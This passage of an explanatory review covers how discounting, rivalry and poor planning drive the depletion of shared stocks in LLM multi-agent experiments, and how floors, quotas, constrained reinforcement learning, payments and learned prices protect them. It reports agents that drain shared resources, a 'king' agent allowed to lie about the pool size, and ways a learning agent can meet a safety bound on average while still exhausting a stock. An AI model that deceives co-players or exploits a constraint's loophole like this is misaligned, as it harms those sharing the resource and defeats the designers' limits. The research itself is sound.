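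This comparison can mislead because, as earlier sections explained, rivalry and underestimating regrowth can both look like impatience. Impatience is a more convincing explanation if one discount factor fits a model's behaviour in several games, and if that behaviour stays the same when only the wording changes. Giving a model its own stock would be a simpler test because it would remove rivalry. But GovSim, the simulation that started this line of research, and the later experiments that build on it all use groups.

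### GovSim and a stock that doubles

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five copies of a language model play fishermen who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months, but the prompt includes no end date, and each fisherman's instructions are to aim for a high income in the long run.

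Of the 13 models in the main comparison, eight never sustained a stock for all 12 months, and several always emptied it in the first month. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs. A 2025 replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the finding that larger models sustain the stock for longer.

A sole owner would have to be extraordinarily impatient to exhaust this lake. As long as no more than 50 tons are left, each ton in the water becomes two tons a month later, so leaving it pays if:

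2γ > 1

An owner with any monthly γ above 0.5 therefore leaves 50 tons each month and catches the other 50. At a γ of 0.5, a ton of fish a year from now would count for 1/4,096 of a ton today. An ordinary discount rate of 5% a year gives a monthly γ of about 0.996. A short horizon changes little, since an owner who knew the lake would close after 12 months would still leave 50 tons every month except the last.

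The threshold for γ is higher when agents share the stock with rivals. Suppose the five fishermen agree to take 10 tons each per month. One who breaks the agreement can empty the lake by taking 60 tons, gaining 50 extra tons now but losing 10 tons in every later month. By Hannesson's formula, keeping the agreement is worthwhile if γ is at least 50/(50 + 10), or about 0.83. At that value, a fish a year away counts for about 11% of a fish today, so even an agent far more impatient than most people could keep to the agreement.

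As before, patience doesn't help an agent that expects the others to deplete the stock. A known end date could also undermine restraint. Everyone would take as much as possible in the last month, which would weaken the reason to hold back in the month before, and so on back to the start. This probably doesn't explain GovSim's early collapses, because the prompt mentions no end date and the models that failed in the first month were mostly the weaker ones.

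Poor planning explains more of the depletion than impatience does. GovSim has two other versions with the same arithmetic as the lake, one in which shepherds share a pasture and one in which factory owners pollute a river. GPT-4o sustained the fish in all five runs, but sustained the pasture or the river in only 3 of 10. GPT-4-turbo also succeeded in all five fishing runs, but in only 1 of the other 10. A model with a fixed discount factor should not become less patient when the resource changes from fish to grass. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the other versions are harder because agents have to keep track of two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

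The stock also lasted four months longer on average when the prompt warned that it would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The warning made the consequences of a large catch easier to see, but gave agents no new reason to value later months. Among the four most successful models tested, agents that could not communicate overused the stock by 22% more than those that could.

### An energy reserve that four agents drained

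Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a slower-growing stock in July 2026. Four copies of one model manage households that produce and use electricity. The households share a reserve that can hold 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and starts at 30, the level at which its logistic regrowth is fastest. Each household needs 10 kWh a night and has a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, which it can keep in its battery or give to the reserve. That leaves each household 2.75 kWh short, for a total shortfall of 11 kWh.

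An agent can cover the shortfall by drawing on the reserve or switching off up to 3 kWh of its demand. The grid supplies anything still missing, at a high cost. Each agent's goal, set in its prompt, is to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasts. Runs last 24 rounds, but the agents don't know this. They also can't communicate or see one another's requests.

The main experiment held demand at 11 kWh and varied the regrowth rate, so demand ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times the most the reserve could regrow in a round. Two further tests brought the number of conditions to six. Each of three models played ten runs in each condition, 180 in total.

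The table shows the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the level of fastest regrowth. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The last three rows show the researchers' calculations of what self-interested rivals would do at different discount factors.

| | Demand 0.8 × peak regrowth | 1.0 × | 1.1 × | 1.2 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
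| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Calculated rivals, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Calculated rivals, γ = 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Calculated rivals, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover demand and depleted it when demand exceeded regrowth. At the highest scarcity, the reserve ran nearly empty in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model. Households had to buy between 93% and 99% of their grid power in the second half of the run, so agents that were supposed to protect their own supply damaged it.

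The agents could have avoided this by each switching off about half a kilowatt-hour of their nightly 10, because demand exceeded peak regrowth by only about 1.8 kWh a round.

### Does the match with impatient rivals show impatience?

At both levels of scarcity, the language models depleted the reserve about as much as calculated rivals with a discount factor γ near 0.9. The matching γ was between 0.91 and 0.92 for GPT-5.4-mini, between 0.90 and 0.91 for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and near 0.90 for Grok-4.3. This is the best evidence so far that language models can behave as if they were impatient.

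However, impatience at these levels would not drain the reserve unless the households were competing. According to the same calculations, a planner acting for all four households would preserve it in the main experiment even at a γ of 0.90. The agents' behaviour therefore resembles impatience combined with competition, but more patient agents competing more strongly might behave in much the same way.

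The results of a test with faster regrowth are harder to explain with a fixed discount factor. The researchers raised the regrowth rate to 0.90 per round and demand to 16.2 kWh, which kept demand at 1.2 times peak regrowth. In this version, calculated rivals with a γ of 0.90 had a gap of only 0.19, while the models' gaps ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. Impatience alone could explain GPT-5.4-mini's results only if its γ were below 0.90 in this test and above 0.91 in the main experiment.

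The prompt may also have misled the agents. Logistic regrowth slows as the reserve falls below half of capacity and stops when it is empty, but the prompt describes the reserve as gaining more when it has room and nothing when it is full. An agent that relied on this description could expect a nearly empty reserve to refill fastest. The prompt does include a warning that heavy use reduces future capacity and the expected inflow for the current round, but it has no record of earlier rounds, which would have let agents notice that the inflow was falling.

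More reasoning effort helped only one model. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's gap fell from 0.46 to 0.10 at the highest scarcity, which suggests much of its overuse came from poor planning. GPT-5.4-mini's gap rose from 0.39 to 0.46, a difference that could be due to chance, and Grok-4.3's hardly changed. Impatience could explain those two results, but so could a false belief about regrowth or an expectation that other agents will take too much.

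Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that limited planning, partial understanding of regrowth or failed coordination could produce the same pattern as impatience, and they do not claim to have measured a discount factor inside the models. Their calculations are also approximate. Each calculated agent always gives, requests and switches off the same fractions, and the search for better strategies may have missed some. The calculations also assume an endless run, whereas the real runs stopped after 24 rounds.

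If short horizons are the cause, that would matter for safety methods such as MONA, which shorten an agent's horizon on purpose. The paper points out that agents without long-term plans of their own can still cause long-term harm as a group.

### When only the wording changes

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication, using the open model Qwen3.5-35B. They varied only how the prompt told agents to reason. The survival scores below appear to be the average share of the 12 rounds that the stock lasted, not the share of runs that reached the end.

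| How agents reason | Survival score |
|---|---|
| Choose the most useful action | 26.5% |
| Predict what the others will do, then respond | 32.2% |
| Work out how the task should be divided, then take one's own part | 85.2% |

The last method, which the paper proposes, includes a step in which agents check whether the resource already has an owner. When the researchers removed this step, survival fell to 58.1%, and the agents tended to divide the whole stock among themselves instead of the smaller amount that would regrow. In a full lake, each of the five agents would then take 20 tons instead of 10. This makes them look impatient, although their mistake is about which amount to divide.

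Predicting the others' behaviour helped less because agents could treat the prediction as a reason to harvest first. As in the original GovSim tests, results also varied between versions with the same arithmetic. With the simplest reasoning method, the score was 46.5% in the lake version and 11.7% in the river version.

Telling agents how they regard one another can also change how well they conserve a shared stock. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added statements about the agents' attitudes, trust or influence to the prompt. They tested four models in groups of three agents, and entirely positive statements led to clearly better conservation than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

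Some models conserved more with positive statements in the prompt than without them, and others conserved less. None of the statements changed the rewards or the length of the game. Telling an agent that the others trust it gives it no reason to value next month's fish more, but can change what it expects them to do.

### When one agent has more power

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies groups in which one agent moves last. Four agents share a pool of up to $120, which doubles after each of 12 rounds, and their prompt includes the number of rounds remaining. In one version, the agents are equals. In another, a "boss" sees what the others have taken before choosing, but has the same $30 limit. In a third, a "king" also moves last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and can lie about it.

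The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds, for the six models in the main comparison.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restraint is easier here than in GovSim because each agent also earns a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool each round. That probably helps explain why almost all the groups of equals succeeded. Newer models were not always more restrained when they had power. In groups with a king, the pool lasted about four rounds on average with GPT-5 but never collapsed with the older GPT-4o.

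Ordinary impatience cannot explain a king who takes everything. Agents earn a third of what they take, plus their share of what remains. Suppose the other three each take $15 from a pool of $120, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns $20, made up of $5 from that and $15 from the remaining $60, and the pool doubles back to $120 for the next round. Taking all $75 earns the king $25 and nothing in later rounds. If the others keep taking $15 each, the king gains by emptying the pool only if its discount factor γ is below 0.2 per round.

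Several models nevertheless took nearly everything. GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what remained when it played the king. Yet in separate questions, all six models had to choose between taking the maximum at once and following a sustainable plan worth more over several rounds, and they chose the sustainable plan 92% to 96% of the time. So GPT-4o-mini could usually recognise that the sustainable plan was better but didn't follow it in the game.

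Other kings behaved as a patient harvester would. In example runs that lasted to the end, kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last round, when they had no future catch to protect.

### When agents need the fish to survive

Even a patient harvester may take too much if it would otherwise starve. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds the risk of starvation to GovSim. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round, and one that can't cover this from its catch or savings leaves the game permanently. In some runs, agents can write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group.

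Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. The five agents together need 35 units per round. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without an agent starving.

| Largest catch the lake can sustain per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

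Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They made almost no difference when fish were scarce. The agents often proposed removing a member to reduce demand, but when they learned from a test run of the law who would have to leave, they passed it only 1.6% of the time.

With a sustainable catch of 28 units, each agent's equal share is 5.6, which is less than it needs. Once its savings run out, an agent that respects the limit leaves the game and gets none of the fish it spared, so it has a reason to take more at any discount factor, including 1. A shared fund of 100 units, which the agents could distribute by law, raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. The fund could do this without making the agents more patient, because it eased their immediate need for fish.

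Longer reasoning also raised survival to 27.5%, in this case by making the agents more willing to remove members. Rehm and the other recent studies used older or smaller models, so the strongest models available in late 2026 might do better.

### Large groups

To scale up, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write their strategies in advance as computer code. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for some strategies that serve the group and others that serve the individual. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can take its equal share of the stock or half of that share. If every agent takes half its share, the stock grows back completely.

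The researchers then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the choices of users who earn more. Populations playing in groups of four ended at 91% on a scale where 0% is the lowest possible total reward and 100% is the highest. Those in groups of 64 ended at 15%, and only 19% of their users still had a strategy meant to serve the group.

Strategies written to serve the group did not always do well either. When all 64 agents used such strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, they reached only about 50% on the same scale. Claude's and GPT's strategies did well in groups of every size if all the agents were trying to serve the group.

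The growth rule shows why group size matters so much. A stock of size s left after the harvest grows by 2s(1 − s/k), where k is the capacity. Suppose one agent always takes its full share while the others always take half.

| Group size | Long-run stock, as a share of capacity | Greedy agent's long-run catch compared with restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 11% less |
| 64 | 98% | 97% more |

In the group of four, an agent that takes the full share eventually loses more than it gains, so a patient agent would hold back if the game went on long enough. Over only 20 rounds, it would still get about 15% more by taking the full share, because the stock takes time to decline. In the group of 64, taking the full share yields almost twice as much in every round, however patient the agent is.

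## Can limits and payments keep a discounting agent from exhausting a stock?

Designers can protect a stock without changing an agent's discount factor γ or replacing its discounted objective by limiting the harvest, paying agents for the fish they leave, or helping agents coordinate. An enforced limit works however impatient the agent is, but someone has to measure the stock. Payments can outweigh impatience, though they may cost more each year than the catch is worth. Signals and gifts between agents don't require anyone to measure the stock, but experimenters have tried them mainly on agents that were already patient enough to gain from conservation.

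### Floors and quotas

A stock floor forbids any harvest that would take the stock below a set size. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) finds that a floor changes nothing if a discounting owner would have kept more fish than it requires anyway. Otherwise, once the stock falls to the floor, the owner holds it there and takes only the growth.

An agent with a γ of 0.95 would normally take all 1,000 tonnes of the example stock. With a floor of 400 tonnes, it takes 600 at once and then 12 at every later step. The agent still discounts future catches at the same rate. It values those later catches at 228 tonnes today and could get 400 by breaking the rule, so evading the floor is always worth 172 tonnes to it. If several agents share the stock, they will also race to catch whatever lies above the floor.

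A quota limits the catch instead, but a fixed quota can empty a stock that disease has reduced, as the fixed catch of 10 tonnes a year did when the stock was below 276 tonnes. A quota can also be too high, like the cap in Rawat's fishery, which allowed catches 50% above the maximum sustainable yield.

A quota set as a share of the current stock rises and falls with the stock. If the agent may take 2.5% of the example stock each year, the stock settles at 500 tonnes from any starting size above zero.

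Both a floor and a proportional quota depend on a survey of the stock. The table shows the level at which an impatient agent would leave the stock if the survey always overestimated it.

| Survey overestimates the stock by | Real stock under a 500-tonne floor | Real stock under a 2.5% quota |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 |
| 25% | 400 | 375 |
| 50% | 333 | 250 |
| 100% | 250 | Falls towards 0 |

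Errors that average to zero can also do harm, because the agent can take fish after a high reading but can't put them back after a low one. Suppose each reading is equally likely to be 20% too high or 20% too low. Under a 500-tonne floor, the agent fishes the stock down to 417 tonnes whenever the reading is too high, and stops when the reading is too low. The stock then stays slightly above 417 tonnes.

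Ekström and colleagues studied a quota that rises with the current biomass and calculated how tight it must be for the nonstop harvesting described earlier to be the best policy. In their example, the quota is M times a basic amount, and nonstop harvesting is best when M is below about 1.73, because a quota that tight protects the population. With a looser quota, the harvester gains by stopping when the population is low, and the level at which it should stop rises as the quota loosens.

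The harvester in this example does not discount, and the population receives steady immigration. The quota allows some catch even when almost no animals are left, so without immigration an impatient harvester could use it to wipe out a small population.

### Putting the limit into the agent's training

A designer can also train an agent to respect a limit by turning the task into a constrained decision problem. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form. The agent chooses a policy π to solve:

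maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r is the expected discounted reward, J_c is the expected discounted cost of breaking the limit, and d is the highest cost the designer will accept. The Lagrangian method replaces the constraint with a fine, λ, on each unit of cost:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π of [ J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) ]

Training alternates between improving the agent's policy for the current fine and adjusting λ. The algorithm raises λ if the cost is above d and lowers it if the cost is below d, but never below zero.

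Suppose the cost is the number of tonnes by which the remaining stock falls short of 400, and d is zero. For an agent with a γ of 0.95, leaving one more tonne below that level pays when:

λ + γ(1 + G′(s)) > 1

where s is the stock left after the harvest. The agent still takes everything if the fine is below 0.0025. At 0.0215 it leaves 200 tonnes, and at 0.0405 it leaves the full 400. The algorithm can find this fine without knowing the growth function, but it needs a reading of the stock at every step. If the readings were 25% too high, the agent would stop at 320 tonnes.

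### How a bound can hold on average and still fail

The cost in this method is usually discounted, like the reward. Suppose a designer counts a cost of 1 for every step on which the stock is empty and sets the bound d to 1. With a γ of 0.95, an agent could empty the stock permanently in every run and still meet the bound if it waited until step 59. Because the cost is also averaged over runs, the agent could instead meet the bound by emptying the stock immediately in one run out of 20 and preserving it in the others.

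*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) allows the reward and the cost to have different discount factors. If the designer raised only the cost's factor, to 0.999, the earliest step at which the agent could permanently exhaust the stock would move from 59 to about 6,900. The agent could empty the stock immediately in only one run out of 1,000. This change would make the problem much smaller without altering how much the agent discounts future catches.

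Li and colleagues use a stricter rule, which the agent must meet at every step. They judge each policy by the worst violation it causes, so good years can't make up for a fatal drop in the stock. If no policy can avoid a violation, the agent tries to make the worst one as small as possible, which in a fishery would usually mean stopping the harvest. In simulated flight tasks, their method allowed less unsafe behaviour than the Lagrangian method they compared it with. None of their tasks involved a renewable stock, and the agent may still break the rule in practice because it learns its safety estimates from data. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires the limit to hold at every step, but keeps the multiplier.

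When growth is random, a series of bad years may break any limit, but a designer can cap the probability that the stock ever becomes unsafe during a run. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) treats the unsafe condition as a state that the system can never leave, so the final state shows whether the run failed. Extinction is already such a state. For a floor from which the stock could recover, the designer adds a yes-or-no record of whether the stock has ever fallen below it.

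The total risk depends heavily on the length of the run. A 0.1% risk per step adds up to about 5% over 50 steps and 63% over 1,000.

Another option is to subtract a large penalty from the reward when the agent fails. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that some finite penalty is always enough to make an optimal agent avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable. In the floor example, a single penalty of more than 172 tonnes would be enough.

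However, the penalty must be prompt. Suppose a stock that falls below its minimum viable size takes 50 steps to die out, and the agent is penalised only when the last fish dies. With a γ of 0.95, the penalty would have to be 13 times larger to have the same effect as an immediate one. Penalising the harvest that makes extinction unavoidable is better.

### Which stocks can still be saved?

In viability theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can stay within every limit forever. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies this idea to a lake polluted by farms. If the system starts outside the kernel, either the lake or the farmers will eventually cross a limit, even under the strictest controls.

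Suppose the example fishery must always hold at least 200 tonnes and supply at least 10 tonnes a year. A stock of 250 tonnes can meet both limits at first, but it grows by only 9.4 tonnes a year, so the fishery will eventually break one of them. The kernel starts at 276 tonnes, the smallest stock that can meet both limits indefinitely. If the town needed 13 tonnes a year, the kernel would be empty, because the stock can never grow that fast.

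De Lara, Gajardo and Ramírez (2009) estimated such kernels for Chilean sea bass and alfonsino in *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models*, using models that track fish of different ages. *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* points out that the limits are partly value judgements. A minimum catch might protect jobs, cover a fleet's fixed costs or secure a food supply.

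The kernel does not depend on the discount factor, and neither does the safety standard that Barfuss and colleagues applied to resources that can collapse. The kernel does depend heavily on the stock's growth rate. If the true intrinsic growth rate is 0.04 instead of 0.05, the kernel in the fishery example starts at 500 tonnes, so a manager who thought 300 tonnes was safe would lose the stock or have to cut the town's supply.

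Discounting still affects what an agent does inside the kernel. An agent with a γ of 0.95 would fish the stock down to about 276 tonnes, where one bad year could push it out of the kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) combines penalties with a reward for keeping the agent's choice of actions varied. This combination favours states where many safe actions remain, and the resulting policies keep some distance from the limits with high probability.

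### Paying for fish left in the water

A payment can make conservation worthwhile for an impatient owner. Suppose an agency pays u per year for every tonne in the water, fishing is free, and a tonne sells for 1. The payment adds u to the return from leaving a tonne, so the rule for the best stock changes from G′(x) = δ to G′(x) + u = δ. To make the owner keep a stock of x, the agency must therefore pay:

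u = δ − G′(x)

With a discount rate of 10%, the example stock would require these payments:

| Payment per tonne per year | Stock kept (tonnes) | Total payment per year | Catch per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 100 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.08 | 300 | 24 | 10.5 |
| 0.10 | 500 | 50 | 12.5 |

A payment of 0.05 has no effect, because even for the first tonne, growth plus the payment only equals the interest. To keep the stock at 500 tonnes, where an extra tonne adds no growth, the payment must equal the full interest. The agency then pays four times what the catch is worth.

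A fixed sum that the owner loses if the stock falls below 500 tonnes would be cheaper. The owner could sell those fish for 500, while the future catch is worth only 125, so the agency would have to make up the difference of 375, or 37.5 a year at 10%.

If the agency can borrow at 2%, it would do better to buy the fishery. An owner with 500 tonnes left should accept slightly more than 500 for the fishery. The agency would then pay about 10 a year in interest and earn 12.5 a year from the catch.

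Errors in measuring the stock change how many fish the owner leaves. If the agency offers 0.10 per tonne but its survey finds only 80% of the fish, the owner receives 0.08 for each tonne actually present and leaves 300 tonnes in the fishery. If the survey finds only half, the owner empties the fishery. The owner also gains by inflating the count, since the agency would then pay for fish that are no longer there.

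For a learning agent, the payment is just a number added to the reward, so it costs the designer nothing. If the agent receives it at each step for the stock left after the harvest, the required amount is:

u = 1 − γ(1 + G′(s))

For a γ of 0.95 and a stock of 400 tonnes, the payment for each tonne the agent leaves is 0.0405, the same as the fine for each missing tonne in the Lagrangian example.

Sharing the stock makes the required payment much larger. With ten agents, each can expect to catch only a tenth of any extra fish it leaves for the next step. To keep 500 tonnes, every agent would need about 0.905 per tonne of the whole stock at each step, compared with 0.05 for a single agent. Even if the agents didn't discount, each would need 0.9. Nearly all the payment compensates each agent for fish the others will catch, so dividing the stock into exclusive shares would usually be a better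 remedy.

### Taxes and learned prices

A constant tax on the catch does not change an owner's best stock level when fishing costs nothing, because the price cancels out of the decision. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) derives a condition in which only the ratio of this step's price to the next step's matters. A price can therefore protect a stock by changing over time, for example by falling when fish are scarce and rising as the stock recovers.

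They trained a policymaker agent to set such prices. Eight harvesters fished four stocks and sold the catch to buyers, and all the agents learned at the same time. The policymaker saw the stocks, but the harvesters saw only past prices, their own fishing effort and their income. The table shows results for a fishery where fish were scarce.

| Prices set by | Episodes ending in depletion | Average stock below its unharvested level |
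|---|---|---|
| The market | 9.79% | 97.3% |
| Policymaker with several goals | 4.59% | 82.1% |
| Policymaker that targets only the stock | 2.24% | 63.3% |

The learned prices reduced depletion, but even the best policymaker left stocks far below their natural size. In the main fishery, where fish were more plentiful, the policymaker with several goals set average prices 170% to 437% above the market's. When Danassis and colleagues rewarded it for staying closer to market prices, the gap shrank to between 17% and 20%. But the fish then lost nearly all of the benefit, with the average stock 33.6% below its natural level, compared with 34% under market prices.

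These prices probably worked mainly by countering rivalry or poor learning, rather than impatience. The harvesters had a γ of 0.99, and a small stock could grow to 2.7 times its size in one step, so a lone harvester had good reason to preserve it. Danassis and colleagues tested the policymaker with errors in the buyers' valuations and the harvesters' effort, but its readings of the stock were always accurate.

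### Taking turns

Agents may also deplete a stock because they can't coordinate. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of fishery, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, 2021) gave all the agents a number that cycled through a fixed sequence, like the days of the week. The number contained no information about the fish, and each agent could see only that number and its own last effort and reward.

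The signal widened the range of scarcity in which agents kept the stock alive for all 500 steps. The increase ranged from 17% to 300% and averaged 46% in groups of up to 64 agents. In one group of four, two agents learned to fish on odd numbers and the other two on even numbers. In a group of two whose signal had three numbers, the agents took turns fishing and then mostly didn't fish on the third step, which may have given the stock time to recover.

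The signal changed neither the rewards nor the discount factor, which was again 0.99, so the improvement came from better coordination and learning. The improvement also depended on the training method, since agents trained with another common algorithm never found a sustainable policy, with or without the signal.

### Gifts between agents

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let ten agents give each other rewards in the orchard game that Perolat and colleagues introduced. When a gift reduced the giver's own reward by as much as the others received, the agents avoided the long collapse that usually occurs during training. When gifts came from a separate budget, the collapse was as deep and as long as without gifts.

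The successful agents eventually almost stopped giving gifts. Lupu and Precup think the penalty for giving taught these agents to use the tagging beam. Early in training, agents often act at random, and a random gift brings a penalty only if another agent is within range. Tagging nearby agents removed them and so avoided the penalty, and the same skill later kept the number of harvesters low enough for the apples to regrow.

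A further test supports this explanation. When Lupu and Precup disabled both gifts and the beam, fully trained agents of every type stripped the orchard. Agents whose gifts came out of their own rewards took longer to become greedy, so gifts may have encouraged some restraint for a while, but they did not remove the incentive to overharvest.

These agents had no way to negotiate or write rules, as the language models in Rehm's experiment did.

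### A learned allocator for people

A central allocator can decide how much each user receives. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained an allocator on simulated players and then tested it with real people. The final version is *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025). Groups of four shared a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, the allocator divided some of the pool among the players, who chose how much of their share to return and kept the rest as earnings. Returned units grew by 40%.

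The learned allocator's players earned about 150% more than players under the best simple rule from the first experiment. That rule gave each player a share in proportion to what they had last returned. It kept 60% of games going for all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still in, because it permanently shut out anyone who returned nothing. The learned allocator kept 65% of games going, often with the whole group still in. When players returned nothing, it usually shut them out for only one to five rounds, then brought them back with a larger offer.

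It also relied on knowing the size of the pool. In simulations where Koster and colleagues gave it false readings, it became more generous and more equal when the pool appeared full, and harsher when the pool appeared empty. An overestimate could therefore make it generous when the pool needed to recover.

A simple formula that copied this behaviour worked almost as well. It shared the pool nearly in proportion to past returns until the pool was almost full, and then more equally. A retrained allocator earned players somewhat more, but players found the formula fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

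The allocator addressed free riding because a player who returned nothing soon lost income. The result may not carry over to a fishery, because the pool grew only when players put something back. Fish left in the water breed without anyone's help, but a fishery manager often can't stop people from taking more than their allocation.

If the manager can only suggest how much to take, the suggestion's effect may not last. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people a default amount to take from a shared resource and let them choose a different amount. A low default reduced harvesting at first, but people soon took as much as those given no default. A high default increased harvesting, and its effect took longer to fade.
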